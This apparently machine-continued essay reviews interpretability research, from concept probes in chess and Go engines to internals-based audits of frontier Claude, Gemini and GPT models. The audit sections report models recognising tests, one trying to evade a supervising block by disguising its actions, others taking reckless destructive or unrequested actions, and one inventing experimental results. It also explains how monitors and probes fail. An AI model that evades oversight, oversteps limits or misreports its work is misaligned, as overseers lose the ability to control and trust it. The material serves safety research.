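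They conclude that a learned preference for safety overrides correct calculation. This is plausible, but the intervention is weaker evidence than it seems. Because most of the solutions are sacrifices, almost any push towards aggressive play should help, even if something else caused the mistakes. Whatever caused them, the mistakes show that a mechanism can be understandable without explaining the program's behaviour. Someone who had found Leela's look-ahead circuit and assumed that it determined the move would have predicted the wrong move in thousands of these positions.

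### Human concepts in unfamiliar positions

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim that better play comes with less human-like thinking. They studied a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search but does much worse at Chess960, where the back-row pieces start in shuffled positions and memorised openings are useless.

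The researchers trained probes to recognise six strategic ideas, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is secure). In the early layers, the best type of probe was correct about 80% to 85% of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to 50% to 65%. They conclude that the model becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable.

However, they compared layers of one model rather than models of different strengths. The last layers choose a move, and may drop information about knight outposts once they have used it. The early layers also hold the board in a nearly unprocessed form, so a probe there might itself compute the concept from the positions of the pieces. McGrath and colleagues' control, a probe trained on the raw board, could rule this out. And in AlphaZero, some concepts, including whether the opponent threatens checkmate,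 became easier to read in later layers.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on 240 Chess960 positions labelled by experts. They report that accuracy dropped by 10% to 20%, and take this as a sign that the model relies on memorised patterns. Their detailed results show smaller drops.

| Strategic idea | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
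| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |

These figures are for the most accurate type of probe, trained on standard chess in both cases. Across all three types, the drops range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and average 7.6. A drop of this size could come from the probe's narrow training data rather than from the model, as with Kumar's deception probes when the style of the answers changed.

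Training the probes on Chess960 positions generally didn't solve the problem, but there were only 40 positions per concept to learn from. The results show that chess concepts are harder to detect in unfamiliar positions, but the claim that strong play requires concepts alien to humans needs better evidence.

### Move 37 and explanations of Go

The best-known example of an alien idea is a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 victory over Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The move, the 37th of the second game, astonished experts. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, note that AlphaGo's team put the chance of a person playing it at one in 10,000. That version of AlphaGo first learned from human games, so even a system trained on human play can find moves that people would almost never choose.

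People can come to understand an unlikely move by playing through the continuations and seeing what the stone achieves later. It is harder to say what general pattern AlphaGo recognised, or whether a person could use it in another game. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) write in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that nobody yet understands the concept behind move 37.

Networks that play Go also contain ordinary human concepts. In 2022, Nicholas Tomlin and colleagues used players' written comments on games to train probes for Go terms. The probes could predict the terms from the activations of two networks, one trained to imitate people and the other trained by reinforcement learning. They worked best on the later layers, the opposite of what Lomasov and colleagues found in chess. Charles Lovering and colleagues studied an AlphaZero trained on Hex, a game about connecting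 opposite sides of a board, and tested both whether the network represented concepts and whether it used them.

Press and Golubev try to explain engine moves without looking inside the engine. Their method, BinProp, has a language model write short programs that check for a motif, a property that a position either has or lacks. BinProp keeps motifs that are more common in winning positions than in losing ones. For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" holds in 61.5% of their winning positions and 5.5% of their losing ones. To explain a move, BinProp chooses motifs that tend to appear after that move but not after a weaker alternative.

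The researchers test each explanation on positions the language model hasn't seen. In one example, Black should capture a pawn on d4 but could take one on b5 with the queen instead. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" separates the positions that follow the two moves, but it is also true after Black plays the right move and later loses the advantage, so it doesn't explain why Black is better. To catch such cases, the test uses eight good positions, eight that follow the weaker move, and eight in which the player has later lost the advantage. A motif's score is its accuracy on the group where it does worst.

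Eight language models scored between 3% and 17% when asked directly for motifs, and between 17% and 30% with BinProp. Claude Fable 5 improved the most, from the lowest score, 3.1%, to the highest, 29.6%. A capable model can therefore explain poorly until it can test its explanations.

However, the absolute scores are hard to interpret, and a score of 30% doesn't mean that people can now understand 30% of an engine's moves. A program that answered at random would be right about half the time on each group, and its lowest score across three groups would average about 35%, which is higher than any of these models scored. Real motifs can score lower because they are often true, or false, of nearly every position from the same game, which gives a score of zero.

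Human opinions were only slightly more favourable. Fifteen titled players compared BinProp's explanations with the direct ones and preferred BinProp's 60% of the time (uncertainty range 49% to 71%). Most of the common motifs, such as having two bishops against one, are familiar to any serious player. The same method found useful motifs in Go, draughts and shogi. But Press and Golubev don't claim that the motifs match an engine's reasoning, so a motif that explained move 37 perfectly might not be the reason AlphaGo played it.

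### New words for machine concepts

Chess players can discuss a position quickly because they share words like "fork" and "pin". Hewitt and colleagues argue that people need new words like these for the concepts of AI systems. They assume that people and machines use different concepts, even where they seem to agree. A neuron that responds to positive reviews may not track what people mean by "sentiment", and calling it a "sentiment neuron" makes the differences easy to overlook. A new word would remind researchers that they still have to find out what the neuron responds to.

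They tested the idea on a language model by adding new words to its vocabulary and training only the vectors for those words. One word stood for responses that the model rates as good. Putting that word in a prompt produces such responses, which people can study to learn what qualities the model rates highly.

One objection is that existing words are enough, since a long description can express almost anything. Hewitt and colleagues reply that a short word is easier to reuse and combine with others. People would struggle to talk about houseboats or courthouses if they had to describe a house every time. They also reject the view that larger models will automatically share human concepts, because a system that surpasses people will probably have more concepts that people lack. This prediction is reasonable, but they don't measure whether the gap between human and machine concepts grows.

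The paper acknowledges that a new word lets people refer to a concept but doesn't tell them what it means. The grandmasters seem to have learned something from AlphaZero's examples without having a name for it. A name would probably help them teach it to other players or argue about when it applies, but people may need to see examples first.

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) suggest that a language model could teach people machine concepts. They describe a hypothetical conversational chess program that works out what a player already understands, introduces a concept called "super_chess_37" and explains it with puzzles. They accept that the approach is a poor fit for models that might deceive people, because it depends on the model's cooperation. Been Kim co-authored this paper, the one on new words and both AlphaZero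 studies, so the four papers aren't independent evidence that people can learn machine concepts.

### Strength, legibility and language models

McGrath and colleagues' training checkpoints are the only evidence in this section that follows human concepts through a series of increasingly strong networks. Probes mostly detected these concepts better as AlphaZero trained, though a few concepts faded from the later layers. But the study tested for the same list of human concepts throughout, so its probes for king safety and mobility would have scored just as well if AlphaZero had also gained many new ideas late in training.

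The grandmaster study shows that some of these new ideas may be learnable, but not what share of them, because the researchers discarded concepts that a weaker network couldn't learn. Some of the discarded directions were probably meaningless, while others might have been real concepts that are hard to teach. Olah guesses that concepts stay crisp but become alien beyond human level. However, a sample chosen for teachability can't show how many concepts are alien. Repeating the extraction at several stages of training, with the same student network each time, would show whether the teachable share falls as AlphaZero gets stronger.

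I think familiar concepts usually remain readable in programs that play better than people, but the programs' additional knowledge is much harder to extract. Schut and colleagues needed a weaker copy of the program, a large collection of games and four world-class players to get a modest result on a handful of concepts.

Language models differ from AlphaZero in some ways that may make them easier to interpret and others that may make them harder. AlphaZero learned to represent mobility and king safety without seeing a human game, so language models, which learn from human text, should share at least as many concepts with people. They can also describe what they are doing in words. But language models cover far more subjects than a board game does, and developers increasingly train them by rewarding correct answers to problems in mathematics and programming. Like self-play, this training can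 reward methods that no person has written down.

Chess researchers can also test what a program teaches, which people in other fields often won't be able to do. If AlphaZero suggests a strange move, researchers can use a strong engine to check whether it works, and they can score a grandmaster's progress against the program's answer. A mathematical proof allows a similar check. But someone trying to learn an unfamiliar concept from a model's advice on politics or business strategy may have no way to tell a deep idea from a mistake.

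## Using internals to audit frontier models in 2025 and 2026

People who audit a language model before release mostly look for concepts that already have names, such as lying, which is easier than extracting a new idea from AlphaZero. AI companies describe these audits in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, published in September 2025, includes an early attempt to audit a leading commercial model by examining its internals.

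If a model recognises that a test scenario is artificial, its good behaviour there may be poor evidence of how it will behave in real use. Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that it was being tested. In the audit, the researchers wanted to know whether it also recognised tests without saying so, and whether recognising them made it behave better.

### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They checked that the SAE worked about as well on other snapshots, then looked for the latents whose average activation rose most between an early snapshot and the final model. Their prompts included "synthetic honeypots", invented scenarios that give the model a motive and an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself.

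The latent that rose most on the honeypots was labelled "fake or suspicious content" and is active on false statements and made-up terms. Latents for fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety also rose on some of the misalignment tests, while latents barely changed on ordinary documents. The researchers measured the honeypot activations on the prompts alone, so the model's own remarks about being tested can't explain the increase. But the honeypots closely resembled scenarios used in training, so Sonnet may have learned to recognise that kind of scenario rather than tests in general.

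A second method exaggerates the difference between two models' output scores:

s_amplified = s_new + α(s_new − s_old).

If the old model gives a word a score of 1 and the new one gives it 3, setting α to 1 produces a score of 5. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the old model, the amplified Sonnet 4.5 said more often that a scenario was a test, and often said so earlier in its answer. Sonnet 4.5's output scores may therefore lean towards such a remark even when the model doesn't make one.

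To find out whether recognising a test affected the model's behaviour, the researchers suppressed 14 directions, one at a time, at every token. Ten were SAE latents. The researchers computed the other four from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activation on "The following is a real scenario" from the activation on "The following is a fictional scenario".

| Test | Answers that mention a test, unaltered model | Misaligned actions, unaltered model | Misaligned actions, directions suppressed | Misaligned actions, Sonnet 4 |
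|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not reported |

As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random latents equally strongly on the honeypots. Mentions of testing fell by a smaller amount, and the model took no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the results. The control is weaker for the four directions taken from prompt pairs, because their lengths weren't matched to those of the random latents.

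The 8–9% rate is the highest among the 14 directions, most of which gave 0% to 5%. With only 100 prompts, an observed rate of 8% is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%. Anthropic points out that suppression never made Sonnet 4.5 worse than Sonnet 4. The two models are too close to distinguish on the honeypots, but the gap is large on research sabotage.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of Google DeepMind's approach to interpretability, calls the 8% more believable than the original 0%. The 0% was suspicious, but the 8% doesn't estimate how often Sonnet would misbehave if it thought a scenario was real. Suppression may also have damaged its judgement. In one transcript, the altered model deleted incriminating files without deliberating in writing, which the unaltered model usually does when it misbehaves. The suppressed directions could also have mixed test awareness with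 ethics, though the researchers thought this less likely because neither the prompt pairs nor the texts that activate the latents refer to good or bad behaviour.

They also checked whether the latents predict behaviour when nobody intervenes. They used 1,000 answers from an earlier snapshot because the final model gave too few answers that didn't mention testing. Among answers that didn't mention a test, four of the latents separated aligned from misaligned ones only slightly better than chance. These latents therefore capture little of what makes the same snapshot behave well on one attempt and badly on another.

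Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognises tests, but that the model had also improved in other ways. The researchers couldn't explain how recognising a test improves the model's behaviour. It might remind the model of its principles, without any plan to deceive.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 treats SAEs, attribution graphs and activation oracles as practical auditing tools, and repeats the experiments on suppressing test awareness. According to a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model can often tell tests from real use without saying so.

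The *Claude Mythos Preview system card* extends the audit to deception during actual work. It describes rare episodes involving earlier versions of the model. In one, supervising software stopped the model from starting a process with elevated permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get round it by disguising its actions. Latents for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during these episodes. Anthropic took this activity as evidence that the model knew it was being deceptive, even where its written reasoning left that unclear.

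Active latents alone can't establish this. A concealment latent might also activate when a model reads a spy novel or reviews an attacker's code. The evidence would be stronger if the latent stayed inactive when the model disguised a file with the user's permission, and if suppressing the latent changed what the model did. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the audit's methods, describes a partial check in which the researchers used gradients to estimate which latents influenced the output. They also steered the audited model with directions for emotions, and used a model that describes activations in words but may invent details. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* adds that Anthropic looked for cases where the model recognized a test without saying so, and studied the effects of suppressing that awareness.

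Anthropic also monitored Mythos Preview's activations across large numbers of transcripts from reinforcement learning. Detection tools suit this task because there are too many transcripts for people to read. A program can flag the few in which a latent such as "security bypass" is strongly active, and people can then read those.

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internals indicate it knows these actions are transgressive. Its written reasoning was also denser and harder to follow than that of earlier models. If this continued, auditors would depend more on internals. However, the later Mythos 5.1 scored better than Mythos 5 for legible reasoning, so the trend has not been steady.

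Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear to largely separate tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. The representations might only reflect differences in wording between the two. Minimal pairs like Wu and Wei's would test this by comparing a conversation with a copy in which only a few details are changed to make it look artificial.

### Written descriptions of Claude Mythos 5.1

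Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 relies on natural language autoencoders, in which one network describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from that description. A version of Claude read transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning, obtained descriptions of Mythos 5.1's activations, and looked for places where the descriptions differed from what the model wrote. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

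The review found ten patterns. In one example, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and wrote that in its own runs the second version "wins decisively", although it had no way to run code. According to the descriptions of its activations at those words, the model had never run the experiment and was inventing the results.

In another, the model spent many simulated months talking with a user who had become dependent on it. It behaved well, repeatedly directing the user towards friends and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the autoencoder correctly described it as a synthetic conversation under evaluation. Judging how much this reveals requires knowing how often the autoencoder describes real users' conversations the same way. For the invented game results, a useful comparison would similarly be a session in which the model had actually run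 the code.

Two of the patterns complicate the findings on Sonnet 4.5, because in both the model thought the environment was fake and misbehaved anyway. In one, it thought it was being tested on whether it would refuse a request, and it complied. Test awareness can accompany worse behaviour as well as better, so an auditor who finds it can't assume that the test made the model look safer than it is.

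Anthropic found no sign of significant misalignment in these patterns and described them as consistent with earlier models. All the activations came from an early snapshot, and most of the transcripts had already been flagged as concerning, so the results don't show how common any pattern is in the released model. The analysis also doesn't describe interventions like those that supported the findings on Sonnet 4.5.

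These audits can't show whether Claude models have become easier or harder to interpret. Anthropic doesn't disclose the models' sizes, and the methods changed between Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5.1. Free-text descriptions can reveal more kinds of problem than a handful of latents, so a longer list of findings might reflect a better tool or a model with more problems.

### How much outsiders can check

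In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" shortly before because, according to the Mythos 5.1 card, it had become less certain after disclosing incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Observed behaviour, rather than a discovery about the models' internals, prompted the change.

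Outside evaluation of Opus 5.5 doesn't fill the gap. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, studied whether the model could speed up AI research. METR had API access for ten working days, and its summary doesn't assess the model's alignment. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

Another concern is that Claude models do much of the auditing. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions, and that Anthropic underestimates test awareness. The first objection applies to the investigator used on Mythos 5.1, since Claude both interpreted the descriptions and grouped the findings. Human review of the groups catches some mistakes, but not problems the investigator never flagged.

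Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted twin, Fable 5.2, expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### Google DeepMind's return to probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, moved towards simpler tools. In March 2025 it reported an experiment on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, which compared linear probes on the original activations with probes that could use only a few SAE latents. Both could do well on familiar kinds of request, but the ordinary linear probes were clearly better on unfamiliar ones. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

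This result is unsurprising because reconstruction error and absorption don't affect a probe on the original activation. But someone has to name the concept before a probe can be used, whereas Anthropic's researchers found the "fake or suspicious content" latent by looking at what had changed during training. The two results are compatible because DeepMind tested how well known concepts could be detected, while Anthropic was looking for unknown ones.

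Later in 2025, Nanda's team proposed a more pragmatic approach to interpretability. According to the review *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, the team argues that researchers should stop aiming to fully reverse-engineer models and should judge their tools by performance on proxy tasks connected to a larger safety aim. The review broadly agrees, but objects that the team doesn't explain how anyone would notice if a proxy stopped tracking that aim.

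Kumar's deception probes scored almost perfectly on clean data but could fail when the style of the answers changed. A team that used the clean-data scores as its proxy would have had no warning of this.

DeepMind also developed probes for monitoring its commercial Gemini models, and published the work in January 2026. Running probes on a deployed model takes little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. The main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Length can matter if, for example, a probe averages its score over every token. If 20 harmful tokens score 10 each and the rest score 0, the average is 2 in a prompt of 100 tokens but only 0.002 in one of 100,000. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, although a longer prompt also gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm.

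Researchers designed probes that coped better with long inputs. They also found that using a probe for the clear cases and a language model for the uncertain ones was more efficient than using the language model on everything. Their work informed how Gemini is monitored for cyber misuse, so probes have moved from research into use. These probes detect a known danger, which doesn't require anyone to understand how Gemini works.

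### OpenAI and open-weight models

In 2025, OpenAI researchers used SAEs to explain why fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice in one narrow area can make it behave badly in many others. They compared SAE latents before and after the fine-tuning, much as Anthropic compared snapshots of Sonnet 4.5, and found latents that seemed to represent undesirable characters. Activating one of these, the "toxic persona" latent, made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned model reduced the misbehaviour. Together, these experiments are stronger evidence that the latent contributes to the misbehaviour than observing that it was active.

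Outside researchers can do similar work if a developer publishes a model's parameters. In 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire trained SAEs on DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and found latents for steps such as backtracking. R1 has almost ten times as many parameters as the largest model in Wu and Wei's probe study, though it uses only a small share of them on each token. The methods can therefore run at this size, but one model isn't enough to tell how the amount left unexplained changes with scale.

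### Forecasts for larger models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for optimism in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He wrote that interpretability was on course to produce an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, meaning a scan with a high probability of detecting a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei worried that AI might advance too quickly for interpretability to mature in time, and called for more research, disclosure by companies and controls on chip exports.

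Amodei expects larger models to be more complicated, but he is betting that interpretability methods will improve faster than the complexity grows. He points out that researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, while even a small model may have a billion concepts. The 30 million figure seems to include every latent in the largest dictionary, even the dead ones. The live ones come to little more than 1% of a billion.

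The plan could still work with low coverage, just as an MRI can be useful without showing every cell. An audit should be judged by the share of serious problems it finds, which can be measured only if someone already knows what the problems are. Amodei describes an exercise that met this condition, in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams, some using interpretability tools, worked out what it was. Repeating the exercise on models of increasing size, with the same time for each audit, would test his bet directly.

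Nanda argued in May 2025 that interpretability won't reliably find deceptive AI. The tools make errors and leave part of the model unexplained, so finding no sign of deception doesn't prove there is none. He still thinks interpretability is worth using as one layer of defence among several. If three independent checks each miss 20% of dangerous cases, only 0.8% get past all three. If the checks tend to miss the same cases, the figure could be close to 20%. Checks of a model's internals are therefore most useful when they fail in different cases from tests of behaviour.

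His argument rests on today's gaps, which are enough to rule out high confidence, so it doesn't depend on larger models being harder to interpret. It does assume the gaps won't close soon. Probes improve as models grow, which supports his case for an additional layer, but a clean result is still not a guarantee, even with better detection of named concepts.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, who proposed new words for machine concepts, predict that systems that surpass people will have more concepts that people lack. Like the last part of Olah's curve, this prediction is about capability more than size. If they are right, an audit that looks for human concepts would cover less and less of what matters as models improve, even if its detectors for those concepts kept getting better.

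An auditor may be able to notice that a model is hiding a plan without understanding every idea in it. The hope is that concealment will stay recognisable even if many of the model's other concepts don't. But looking for concealment can fail even when the concepts are familiar. In one of the patterns in Mythos 5.1, the model took a consequential action that the user hadn't asked for, while its activations, as the autoencoder described them, represented the user as having approved it. A detector for deception or awareness of wrongdoing might have found nothing.
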